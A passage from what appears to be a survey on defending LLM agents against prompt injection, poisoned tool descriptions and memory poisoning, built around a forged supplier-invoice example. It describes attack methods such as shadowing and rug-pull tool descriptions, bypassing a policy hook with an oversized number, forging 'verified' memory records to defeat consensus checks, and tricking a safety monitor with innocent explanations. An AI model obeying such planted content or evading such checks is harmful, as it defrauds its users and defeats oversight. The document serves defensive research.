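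A malicious tool may not need to run to do harm. In what Guo and colleagues call a shadowing attack, the description of one tool changes how the model uses another. Suppose the invoice assistant also has a calendar tool whose description says that all supplier payments now go through a new clearing account. The model might then call the legitimate payment tool with the attacker's account number. A permission check on the calendar tool would not prevent this, because the model never calls that tool.

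Guo and colleagues also tried descriptions that presented a legitimate tool as outdated and recommended a malicious replacement. Such attacks usually worked in their tests, but they ran each one only ten times. Huang and colleagues cite a larger test, MCPTox, whose 1,312 malicious test cases, built on 45 live MCP servers, succeeded up to 72.8% of the time against the 20 agents tested. Those agents used models such as o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. *MCP-ITP* reports that the usual injection methods work much less well in a tool description than in a tool result, so attackers have to write specifically for tool descriptions.

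The client software matters as well as the model. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tried four poisoning attacks on seven clients, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Five had no static validation, meaning they did not inspect descriptions for suspicious content before using them. The same model produced different outcomes in different clients, and the researchers conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Because they kept the model largely constant, their experiment shows that the client makes a difference, but not that it matters more than the model.

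### What one approval covers

Many clients ask the user to approve a tool before its first use. The user approves the tool's current name and description, but the supplier can later change the tool. In the version of the rug pull attack that Guo and colleagues tested, the attacker rewrites the description remotely after people have installed the tool. A runtime can detect this by comparing the description with a stored fingerprint of the approved one, and can then ask for approval again. But this check won't reveal new code on a remote server if the description stays the same. It may also miss a switch to a different server, since clients typically trust a tool's identifier rather than its address, as Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out. Signing tool versions and scanning them again after updates can close part of this gap, but the deployer can't do that alone.

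Approving a tool also does little to verify later calls to it, even if the tool hasn't changed. If the bookkeeper approves the payment tool in June, the account number in September's call is still unverified. Asking the user to approve every call solves this in principle, but Huang and colleagues found that although Claude Desktop and Cline showed all the arguments, users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. The stolen credentials in the "sidenote" were outside the visible area. Users who approve dozens of harmless calls a day also stop reading carefully. An approval window for payments would be easier to use if it showed the payee, the amount, and whether the firm had paid this account before.

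Asking users to approve only risky operations reduces the number of prompts, but someone has to decide which operations are risky. The client that Guo and colleagues tested required approval for deleting files or running code, but not for reading or creating files, so attackers could copy a configuration file without triggering a prompt. MCP servers can use annotations to label their own tools as read-only or destructive. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) discusses these annotations and their limits. A client could skip approval for tools labelled read-only, but a malicious supplier can mislabel a tool. Under MCP's safety principles, hosts should therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

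### Four places to intercept a call

A deployer can also have software check each call against a written policy. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) compares four places to run this check in Oathpost, a system Shaw built. At each place, a small front end sends the proposed call to the same decision point, which applies the policy, returns a verdict and records it.

The places differ in what information the front end can pass on. Shaw ran 1,540 test cases through each and used the wrapper as the baseline.

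| Place | Information it can pass on | Cases it evaluated | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper in the agent's process | All arguments and the tool's definition, but no network destination | 1,540 | 39.5 ms |
| MCP gateway in front of a tool server | Tool name and arguments | 345 | 91.8 ms |
| Network proxy | Destination and the fields of a JSON request | 1,173 | 54.7 ms |
| Pre-tool hook in a coding agent | Tool name and input as the coding agent reports them | 347 | 43.9 ms |

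Shaw used differential testing, which gives the same input to systems that should behave alike and compares what they do. The tests used 180 cases that came with Oathpost and 1,360 that combined different policy rules with awkward inputs, such as enormous numbers, look-alike letters and odd spellings of network addresses. In the 1,865 comparisons where the gateway, proxy or hook could carry the case and reach a decision, Shaw found no difference from the wrapper in the verdict, the reasons or the audit record.

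The hook failed on five generated cases because it first measured the size of the input with a software package that only accepts whole numbers smaller in magnitude than $2^{53}$. The policy capped the number of search results at 100, so a request for $10^{30}$ results should have been denied. The other three front ends sent this request to the decision point, which denied it. When the hook's package returned an error, the hook treated the input as too large and never contacted the decision point.

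If the session is set to fail closed, the hook then refuses the call but leaves no record of a decision. If it is set to fail open, the hook returns no verdict and only increments a counter, and the coding agent's own permission system decides whether the call runs. Fail-open was the default even for roles that were supposed to enforce the policy. An attacker who could influence the arguments could therefore bypass the policy by adding one huge number. Shaw demonstrated this on the hook alone, with a stand-in for the decision point, and did not test whether a real coding agent would then run the call.

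The case counts for the gateway and the hook are low mostly because of how Shaw configured the tests, not because of limits of the front ends. The configuration accounts for 878 of the gateway's 1,195 missing cases and 857 of the hook's 1,188. In deployment, however, if a call reaches Oathpost's decision point without a destination, a rule that permits only certain destinations counts as "not applicable" and the call goes through. A deployer who wrote a strict list of permitted hosts but installed a gateway with no destination settings would have no control over destinations.

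Shaw also deliberately broke the front ends to check whether the tests could detect the faults. When a front end dropped a call's arguments, the verdict often stayed the same because no rule depended on them. In 97 of 217 such cases, the loss was detectable only by comparing the original call with the request that reached the decision point. A gateway that silently dropped account numbers could therefore pass every test until someone wrote a rule that depended on them.

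This is one system, which its author built and tested on a laptop with artificial cases. The gateway used the June 2025 version of MCP, while the latest version dates from July 28, 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The hook's defect is specific to Oathpost, but any front end that filters calls before consulting the policy could have a similar one.

Shaw assumes that the call passes the interception point. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) examined that assumption in *guardscope*. They listed 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and worked out which ones each kind of control covers. A plain gateway covers one route, calls to tool servers over HTTP. It misses shell commands, direct network connections and tool servers that run as local processes. An agent's own permission system covers five routes.

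Five of the 15 routes bypass every control except one in the operating system's kernel, the core software that handles all file and network access. These five include background programs that keep running after a call ends and jobs the agent hands to a scheduler. A kernel control could in principle cover at least 13 routes, but it receives only low-level events, such as the opening of a file, not the tool's name or the user's session.

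Toyoda and colleagues confirmed their predictions in real runs for four of the 15 routes; their predictions for the other 11 rest on analysis alone. The runs also showed that a product doesn't always do what its position allows. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of 15 test actions and missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls. Toyoda and colleagues count an action as checked if it passed through a control, whether or not the control made the right decision.

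### Where the changed bank account is visible

Shaw did not test payments, but the information each front end can pass on is enough to work out the invoice case.

A wrapper around the payment function receives the payee, the amount and the account number. An MCP gateway in front of the payment server receives the same arguments if the deployer routes the server through it. If the payment server runs as a local process on the bookkeeper's computer, a plain HTTP gateway receives nothing. A pre-tool hook also receives the account number, but only if the assistant's software offers such hooks.

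The network proxy is the least certain of the four. It can find the account number if the payment travels as a JSON request it can read. If the payment server is local, the proxy receives only the server's outgoing traffic, in whatever format the supplier chose, and only if that traffic goes through the proxy. A rule about destinations doesn't help either, because the assistant sends the forged payment to the firm's usual payment service and only the account number is wrong.

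So all four can receive the new account number under the right conditions, but none can detect from the call alone that it is new. They also don't pass on the email the model copied it from. The earlier call that fetched that email looked harmless, and a reasonable policy would have allowed it. To stop the payment, the decision point needs the supplier's known account number to compare with the one in the call.

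With that record, a rule like the one in the Progent example can hold the payment until the bookkeeper phones the supplier. The rule will also delay payment when a supplier really has changed banks, which seems a minor drawback. But the record has to come from somewhere the attacker can't write to, and the assistant's own memory may not qualify.

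## The trust boundary between an agent and its memory

Whether the assistant's memory can be trusted depends on who can write to it. Suppose that in June the assistant reads an email that appears to come from a supplier and gives new bank details. No payment is due, so the assistant saves the account number and the session ends. In July the real supplier sends an invoice. The runtime retrieves the assistant's notes on the supplier and adds the saved account number to the prompt, and the assistant pays the attacker. Nothing in the July mail is false, and a Progent-style rule allows the payment.

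### Kinds of memory

An agent's memory can take four forms, and one agent may combine several.

| Kind | How it works | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | The text of the current session; the runtime drops the oldest part when it gets too long | The June email, while the assistant is reading it |
| Stored notes | Short facts that the runtime saves and adds to later prompts | The supplier's account number |
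| Retrieved documents | Text cut into chunks; the runtime fetches the chunks closest in meaning to the request | Passages from old emails and conversations |
| Shared memory | A store that several agents or users can read and write | A supplier list used by the bookkeeper's and the purchasing manager's assistants |

Stored notes can be a plain list or can be written and updated by a second model. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested both. Its example of the second type is Mem0, an open-source system in which a model condenses each exchange into short facts and reconciles them with older ones. This could hurt the invoice firm, because the forged account number contradicts the genuine one, and if Mem0 keeps only the newer fact, the genuine number is lost.

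Some agents also store their past decisions and checks. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) calls this the reasoning store and separates it from the general store of facts because an agent treats these records as evidence of work it has already done.

### Write, retrieval and use

Trust in a memory entry needs checking when the runtime writes it, at retrieval and at use. The first check is whether the source may put this content into memory. The second is whether the current user and task should get the entry. The third is whether the entry may determine an action, such as where to send a payment. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) adds phases for storage, sharing and deletion.

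Attackers can get content into an agent's memory in several ways. Some can write directly to the store, for instance through a compromised plug-in. Others ask the agent ordinary-looking questions and let it save the exchange. The least privileged attackers control only a web page or email that the agent reads. An attacker with direct access needs to poison very few records. Lin and colleagues report that one such attack, AgentPoison, succeeded over 80% of the time while poisoning less than 0.1% of the records.

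In June the account number reaches the model inside a tool result, but in July the runtime places it in the system prompt, next to the deployer's own instructions and without the signs that it came from a stranger. Das and colleagues point out that models treat the system prompt as highly trusted, so a stored attack bypasses defences designed for tool results and even benefits from training that teaches models to respect the system prompt.

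An agent can make this worse when it rewrites information as notes. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the agents relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes. Similarly, an email saying that the supplier "is moving to" a new bank could become a note that states the supplier's account number as fact.

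Chu observes that when a monitor examines one session at a time, the injection looks like a normal write and the exploitation looks like a normal read.

Das and colleagues measured how long a planted memory stays dangerous. They simulated an email assistant and an attacker who could only send it mail. One email plants an instruction in the assistant's memory. Up to 100 harmless sessions later, the user brings up a sensitive subject such as tax or health, and the instruction makes the assistant send the user's message to the attacker. The attacks were adaptive, with an automated search refining the emails against each type of memory and each defence. The researchers then tested the best email on new cases.

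Waiting longer did not weaken the attack. With no defence, after 100 harmless sessions, it succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and 15% to 85% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

### Restricting what the agent remembers

The same researchers tested four defences. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 sessions. Each attack success rate covers all the types of memory the defence applies to. Utility is the average over seven kinds of task, measured when the agent retrieves chunks of past conversations.

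| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 99% | |
| Store only what the user writes | 5–10% | 89% | The agent forgets its own earlier suggestions |
| Store nothing after the agent opens untrusted content | 0–5% | 71% | The agent remembers nothing from sessions that involve the inbox |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 20–85% | 89% | Long entries lose their meaning |
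| Label entries by origin and block sending after the agent reads tainted ones | 0% | 71% | The agent cannot read mail and then send a reply |

The averages don't show that some kinds of task fail completely under the labelling defence. It barely affects tasks that only involve reading or remembering, but it stops every task that involves reading the inbox and replying, which is much of what people want from an email assistant.

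These attacks steal data, whereas the forged invoice plants a false fact, so the results only partly apply to it. The length limit would not help the invoice firm because an account number easily fits into 80 characters. Storing only what the bookkeeper writes would work much better. The bookkeeper can phone the supplier, type in the bank details once, and have a record that no email can change. This protection fails if the bookkeeper pastes text from the forged email into the chat and the runtime treats it as the bookkeeper's own words.

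The deployer can also lock details in memory after confirming them. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool that screens memory using published rules and compares cryptographic fingerprints to detect any change to values that should stay fixed. Knowing about the fingerprint check doesn't help an attacker get around it, but the check can't detect that a value was already false when first saved. The tool's rules for spotting sensitive data are easier to evade, for example by encoding the text or using look-alike letters.

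### Provenance recorded at write time

The runtime has to record an entry's source when it writes the entry, because by July the email has left the working context and the note contains only a name and a number.

The labelling defence in the table does this with a simple form of information-flow control. Once a session opens untrusted content, the runtime marks the session as tainted and permanently labels every entry the session writes afterwards as tainted. Any later session that retrieves such an entry becomes tainted too, and the runtime blocks all sending tools in tainted sessions. Das and colleagues prove that their two-session attack can't succeed against this defence, because the planted instruction has to be in the prompt to have any effect, and retrieving it taints the session and so blocks sending. However, if the invoice firm counted payment as a sending tool, the policy would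 block every invoice job at the start, when the assistant reads the mail.

The proof assumes that the labels follow the data everywhere, but the software didn't ensure this. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's own code with the model GLM-5 and recorded four successful attacks in 40 cases under this policy, which was supposed to allow none. The mail-search tool had marked the session as untrusted in one part of the program but not in the part that controlled sending. The logs show that the block failed in sessions where the agent had read untrusted mail, but they don't establish that stored memories caused the four leaks.

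Labels also don't protect the agent if an attacker can write them. Karamchandani and colleagues studied an attacker who can write to the store and adds records that look like the agent's own past decisions, labelled as verified. The records state that a safety check has already taken place, rather than telling the agent to skip it. In the invoice case, such a record might state that somebody had confirmed the new account by phone. Only the runtime should therefore be able to set the labels, based on the channel the content came through.

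Karamchandani and colleagues' own defence, SENTINEL, checks entries for five structural signs of forged reasoning before storing them. In tests with three kinds of agent and three models, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time without a defence and as little as 0% with SENTINEL, which flagged none of 326 genuine records. SENTINEL uses fixed scoring rules, and the researchers left tests against attackers with full knowledge of those rules to future work. The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that SENTINEL would stop attacks that anticipate it.

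Provenance also helps with cleanup. If the firm discovers the fraud and deletes the June email, the saved note remains, along with anything the assistant derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment on agents that turn past work into reusable skills, in which removing only the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. A deployer can undo derived entries this way only if each entry links to its sources or if there are older copies of the whole memory to restore.

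### Comparing memories with each other

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for memories that are inconsistent with the rest. It targets records that seem harmless alone and cause trouble only in a particular context. For example, advice to prioritise urgent-looking emails is usually reasonable but becomes harmful when a phishing email arrives.

For each request, the agent retrieves several memories. The model works out separately what each memory $m_i$ implies for the request, then reduces its reasoning to a path $\hat\rho_i$, a chain of things and the relations between them. A scoring function measures how far each path departs from the whole set $\hat P$, and A-MemGuard discards the memory if

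$$S_{\mathrm{div}}(\hat\rho_i, \hat P) > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. It saves the discarded path in a separate store of "lessons". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and revises it if it resembles an earlier mistake.

Wei and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model, both now old. On an agent that handles hospital records, it cut the rate at which AgentPoison's poisoned records got through retrieval from 100% to about 2% or less. This fits the paper's headline claim of a reduction of over 95%. The share of attacks that achieved their final goal fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36% on that agent and from 28–54% to 18–43% on a question-answering agent. The success rate of an attacker who poisoned memory through ordinary queries fell from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy on harmless hospital tasks dropped from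 83.0% to 71.3% in one configuration and rose slightly in another.

Retrieving more memories made the comparison more reliable. In one configuration, the final attack success rate was 42% when the agent retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight. A vote should improve in this way if most of the memories are genuine, which Wei and colleagues state as an assumption. Karamchandani and colleagues defeated A-MemGuard by adding forged records that cited one another until they formed the majority.

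Jiang and colleagues tested their own version of A-MemGuard against the Trojan Hippo attacks. With Kimi K2.5 and retrieved documents, it reduced the attacks' success rate only from 80% to 70%. A simpler defence, in which a language model inspected each record separately, reduced it to 0%. Wei and colleagues had found separate inspection inadequate, but a Trojan Hippo record contains an instruction to send data to an outsider, which is probably easier to recognise on its own than misleading advice.

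This method is hard to apply to the saved bank details. If the assistant retrieves three old payments and the June note, all four may produce the same chain (this supplier has this account), differing only in the digits. To catch the difference, the scoring function would have to treat different digits as a serious disagreement, but it would then also reject a genuine change of bank. If the memory software has kept only the latest number, the method has nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard for its own tests, skips the check when the agent has only one record, because a consensus is then undefined.

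### A protected parallel record for long tasks

An attacker can also exploit working context by spreading an attack over many steps of one task. Each step looks harmless, and later text buries the early warning signs. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a second, much shorter record just for security. The idea comes from the shadow stack, a protected copy of a program's return addresses that lets a computer detect tampering with the originals.

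ShadowMem runs a small model alongside the agent. Before each tool call, the model updates a record of what matters for safety, such as the user's original intent and any suspicious content so far. It then judges the proposed call using this record instead of the full history. If it rejects the call, the agent stops and a person receives the reason. The researchers trained the model by rewarding both correct judgements and record entries that led to correct judgements several steps later.

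They tested two kinds of attacker:

- A malicious user leads the agent through a chain of harmless-looking calls. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of legitimate tasks. After training, at most 41 attacks and 18 harmless tasks remained for this test, so these percentages are imprecise.
- An outsider plants a series of instructions in tool results. The success rate fell from 93–98% to 0.0% on three models, and utility fell by less than three percentage points.

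The parallel record contributed to the result. When the same small model was trained to judge calls from the full history, malicious users succeeded 16.7% of the time and utility was 77.8%. Training was just as important, because the untrained version blocked every attack by rejecting everything.

In the malicious-user setting, adaptive attackers who knew the design and tried to manipulate both the record and the judgement succeeded 12.5% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when the attacker was a strong coding agent that could read the record and the reasons for each rejection. This attacker succeeded by supplying innocent explanations that nothing in the task could contradict. A claim that the supplier has changed banks is an explanation of this kind.

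The researchers put memory poisoning outside ShadowMem's scope because its record starts empty with each task. In the invoice case, the record might note in June that an unverified email supplied the account number, but that note would be gone by July.

### PerMIT's guarantees

PerMIT keeps untrusted memories away from the agent until somebody approves them. Jiang and colleagues treat only text that the user types as trusted from the start. PerMIT stores everything from tools, files and web pages, including pasted text, as untrusted. The agent that plans and calls tools receives only a handle for this content, a placeholder that reveals nothing about it. A separate model without tool access reads the untrusted memory and finds the requested value.

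In July, the agent asks for the supplier's account number and receives a handle. When it puts the handle into the payment call, a confirmation gate displays the exact number, the bookkeeper's instruction and the source, here the mail tool. If the bookkeeper approves, the payment goes ahead with that number, and otherwise it stops.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. *Action Integrity* means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed exactly or something the user approved, character for character, for that particular tool. *Reasoning Integrity* concerns what the agent does more generally. Take two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, in which the user types the same things but the untrusted content differs. If everything displayed to the user and every decision at the gate are also the same, the agent behaves identically:

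$$DT(\rho_1) = DT(\rho_2) \implies B(\rho_1) = B(\rho_2)$$

Here $DT$ is the complete record of displays and decisions, and $B$ is the agent's observable behaviour. Hidden content can therefore influence the agent only through that record.

Both theorems assume that labels correctly reflect the source, that stored entries never change, and that the gate displays exactly what it will release. Reasoning Integrity also requires the two runs to start from matching states and use the same random choices and step timing. Action Integrity requires the stronger assumption that a user who approves a value really intends it for that tool.

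For the invoice firm, this last assumption is the weak point. If a tired bookkeeper approves the forged account number, the theorem still holds but the firm loses the money. Approvals are also reusable, so the August payment to the same account would need no new approval. An approval covers a value and a tool, but not the purpose, the date or the other values in the call, so the agent could combine an account approved for one supplier with an amount approved for another. The theorems also do not cover timing leaks or a compromised runtime.

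The researchers checked the core of both proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The checked part covers a single user and runs of any length. Some extensions, including the rules for sharing memory between users, have only written proofs. Machine checking can show that the theorems follow from the model of the software, but not that a deployed runtime matches that model, and the faulty mail-search tool shows how easily the two can differ.

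Jiang and colleagues also ran PerMIT on the Trojan Hippo tasks with seven models. They placed the poison in untrusted memory, ran a later session, and separately tried to pass the attacker's address to the mail tool. No attack succeeded when a language model made the decisions at the gate. This is little evidence of protection for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, because every attack on them failed even without a defence. On Kimi K2.5, attacks succeeded 80% of the time with undefended retrieved documents and 10% of the time with a PerMIT gate that approved everything. Most of that improvement therefore didn't depend on the gate's decisions, but PerMIT also retrieves memories differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the handles.

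Average utility was 89% to 98% when every decision at the gate was correct and 71% to 96% when language models made the decisions. The agent's own model wrongly rejected 3% to 14% of harmless requests, and two small models wrongly rejected 5% to 34%. Nobody has yet tried to find content that persuades these models to approve it, which is the obvious next attack.

### Memory shared between users

The invoice firm might let the purchasing manager's assistant use the same memory as the bookkeeper's. Private data can then leak without an attacker. *Agents That Know Too Much* points out that something an agent saves in one user's session can appear in another user's. If the bookkeeper discusses a colleague's salary advance, the bookkeeper's assistant may save a note about it, and a search for July's expenses may bring that note into the manager's prompt.

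Giving each user a separate store is the simplest remedy. The runtime should choose the store from the user's login before it searches, so the model never receives another user's notes and doesn't have to keep them secret. But each assistant then has to learn the suppliers' details separately. Collaborative Memory, a system that Jiang and colleagues discuss, keeps private and shared entries, records each entry's provenance, and applies to both reading and writing a set of access rules that can change over time.

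Access rules get harder to apply when the agent combines entries. A summary of the month's spending may draw on the salary note without naming anyone. Lin and colleagues stress that a system must specify who may retrieve such derived records. A cautious deployer would show the summary only to people who may read all its sources. Someone may also piece together a private fact from several harmless answers in different sessions. Among the mechanisms that *Agents That Know Too Much* reviews, only information-flow control covers this risk.

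Other defences look for signs of deliberate abuse. *MemPot* plants decoy records that people trying to extract the memory's contents are likely to retrieve and ordinary users are not. It then applies a statistical test to decide when the pattern of requests is suspicious. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) addresses memory poisoning by an attacker who controls a few user accounts. It checks the metadata of the retrieved entries for signs of coordination, which a check on content alone would miss.

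Access rules don't stop an authorised user from saving something false. PerMIT addresses this by counting users' approvals. In one configuration, an entry becomes available to everyone without further checks after ten users have approved it for the same tool, and a rejection can send it to a panel of up to 31 later users. If honest reviewers each catch a poisoned entry 60% of the time, the chance that it is approved for everyone is at most 0.9% per attempt. In a test with communities of up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted attacks gained this approval. But the risk is higher when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. For example, ten people might all approve a forged account number because it looks plausible and none of them phoned the supplier to check it.

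## Local measures that limit what an agent can do

Human approval protects the firm only if people check what they approve. Local enforcement relies less on their attention, because ordinary code in the runtime decides whether a proposed action may run. An attacker may manipulate the model into proposing a payment, but the code applies the same rule regardless of what led to the proposal. How much the rule can stop depends on the information the code has about the action, which may range from just the network address it contacts to the origin of every value in it.

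### Sandboxes and restricted networks

Li, Li and Li (2026) argue in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default, partly because weak isolation lets an attacker who compromises one component move into the rest of the runtime. They argue from the design and report no experiments, but the audit of OpenClaw's code found faults that fit their argument.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the runtime executes the agent's commands. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which each command can read the system files it needs but can write only to a temporary copy of the working folder. The network is off by default. If a tool has declared that it needs the network, its traffic goes through a local proxy with a list of permitted hosts. When the command finishes, the software lists every file the command created, changed or deleted.

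For the invoice firm, the sandbox limits the damage if a malicious attachment takes over the program that opens it. The attacker's code can't read files outside the sandbox or send anything to an unlisted host. But the payment service has to be on the list, so the sandbox doesn't stop a payment to the wrong account. It also doesn't prevent harm inside the working area. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a cleanup command deleted many files, all in the folder it was allowed to change.

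### Permission policies

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the permission system from the earlier examples, checks the tool call itself against a policy, which is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids matching calls. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an explanation so the agent can try something else.

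Nobody can write a new policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts one from the user's words before the agent has read anything untrusted. The model also proposes changes as tool results come in, and an attacker may influence those proposals. Progent therefore compares each proposal with the current policy. Write $A(P)$ for the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. Progent adopts a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

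$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be true, makes this comparison. Any other change needs approval, so the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

Suppose a malicious invoice contains an instruction to forward the firm's inbox. If Progent's current policy doesn't allow sending mail, the model would have to propose adding that permission, and the change would need approval. A false account number is harder to stop. If the initial policy allows payments to any account, the model may read the forged invoice and propose limiting payments to the account listed there. Because the new policy allows fewer calls, Progent adopts it without approval. The policy still permits payment to the attacker but blocks payment to the supplier.

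The deployer can prevent this with a fixed policy. Progent applies it before the drafted policy, and no update can override it. The earlier rule that permits payments only to known suppliers' saved accounts would be enough.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks there succeeded, and with it only 1.0% did. On Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Utility stayed about the same on both benchmarks. These tests approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so monotonic confinement gave no protection and the low rates came from the quality of the policies the model wrote. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone lowered the rate to 2.5%, and the rate fell to 0% when a security-conscious person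 reviewed that policy and every expansion.

Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped those too, but writing them required knowing which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on whether the hand-written policies are correct and complete. Progent also doesn't restrict the text an agent writes, so it doesn't stop an attacker who only wants the assistant to tell the bookkeeper something false.

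### Approvals for one exact call

PerMIT's approvals cover a value and a tool, so an agent can reuse an approved account with a different amount. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to one session and to the exact arguments of the call. Each approval also expires and can be used only a limited number of times. If the bookkeeper approves a payment of €400 to one account, a call with another amount or account needs a new approval. An email stating that the manager has already agreed has no effect, because AGATE accepts approvals only from the host application or from rules the operator set in advance.

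AGATE also checks where the data in a call came from. In one example, a maintenance guide includes a step in which the agent copies a "deployment check" value, actually the server's secret key, from a local file into a public internet address record. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, so a check on either step alone would probably allow it. AGATE stores fingerprints of short stretches of text from registered sources, looks for the same text in later calls, and makes its decision without a language model.

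Matching text this way misses some actions it should block and blocks some harmless ones. In tests with business tools, rewriting a parameter was enough to get past the check. AGATE also denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, because legitimate tasks often involve copying text from one place to another.

### Separating the planner from the reader

The measures so far let the planning model read hostile text and then check what it proposes. The dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, keeps that text away from the planning model. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls the tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that symbolic names can stand in for the quarantined model's answers,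 so that the privileged model can pass the answers to tools without reading them. PerMIT's handles apply the same idea to memory.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, takes this further by having the privileged model write a whole program from the user's request. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
mail    = read_mail(from = supplier)
details = ask_reader(mail, "order number, amount, account")
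order   = get_order(details.order_number)
if order.amount == details.amount:
    pay(supplier, details.account, order.amount)
```

The program is written before the email is read. If the invoice contains an instruction to make a second payment, the instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but the model cannot add a line to the program. The attacker can still influence what the quarantined model returns as `details.account`, and the program passes that value to the payment tool.

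The same weakness can leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) considers an agent whose quarantined model drafts a reply from an email and some private notes. A planted instruction makes the model quote the notes in its draft, and the agent sends the draft using only the tool calls that the planner chose. To stop the leak, the runtime needs a record that the draft contains private material. The paper describes a version of the pattern that adds tags to record this.

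### The label rule

Information-flow control supplies that record by attaching a label to every piece of data, and ordinary code works out the label of anything derived from that data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels, which are trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$) for integrity, and public ($\mathbf{L}$, for low) or secret ($\mathbf{H}$, for high) for confidentiality. Untrusted and secret are the more restrictive labels.

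If a result $r$ depends on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its label is

$$\ell(r) = \ell(x_1) \sqcup \ell(x_2) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(x_n),$$

where $\sqcup$, the join, gives the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of its inputs. Combining trusted secret data with untrusted public data gives a result that is both untrusted and secret:

$$(\mathbf{T}, \mathbf{H}) \sqcup (\mathbf{U}, \mathbf{L}) = (\mathbf{U}, \mathbf{H}).$$

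The rule treats a language model as a step that mixes everything in its prompt. If one email in the prompt is untrusted, the whole reply is untrusted, because the software can't reliably determine which parts of the reply the email influenced.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this rule in FIDES, an agent system from Microsoft. Before each tool call, the code checks the labels against a policy. Write $\ell_f$ for the label of the decision to call a tool, which comes from the context in which the model made that decision, and $\ell(a_i)$ for the label of each argument. The strict policy for consequential actions requires the integrity part of the combined label to be trusted:

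$$\ell_f \sqcup \ell(a_1) \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell(a_n) = (\mathbf{T}, \cdot).$$

The dot means that the confidentiality part can take any value. A looser policy checks only $\ell_f$, or $\ell_f$ and selected arguments. For example, it might require a trusted recipient for a message but allow untrusted text in the body.

A separate policy covers confidentiality. Instead of marking data "secret" or "public", a label can list the people who may read it. If the bookkeeper and the supplier may read the invoice, and the bookkeeper and the purchasing manager may read the order, only the bookkeeper may read a summary of both. The assistant can send the summary only if every recipient is on the summary's list.

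### The invoice under the label rule

Suppose the bookkeeper's request and the order record are trusted, and the mail is untrusted. An ordinary agent reads the whole invoice, so its context becomes untrusted:

$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}.$$

Any payment the agent then proposes is also untrusted, so the policy blocks it. This stops an extra payment requested by a planted instruction, but also the legitimate payment the bookkeeper asked for.

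FIDES avoids much of this by hiding the mail from the planner. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the current context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still read fields with acceptable labels, such as a date that the mail service filled in. Its context stays trusted, and it can pass the hidden account number to the payment tool by using the variable's name.

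| How the agent proposes the payment | Decision to pay | Account number | If the policy checks only the decision | If it also checks the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reading the mail, genuine or forged | $\mathbf{U}$ | $\mathbf{U}$ | Blocked | Blocked |
| With the mail hidden, using the account in it | $\mathbf{T}$ | $\mathbf{U}$ | Paid | Blocked |
| With the mail hidden, using the account in the firm's protected supplier record | $\mathbf{T}$ | $\mathbf{T}$ | Paid | Paid |

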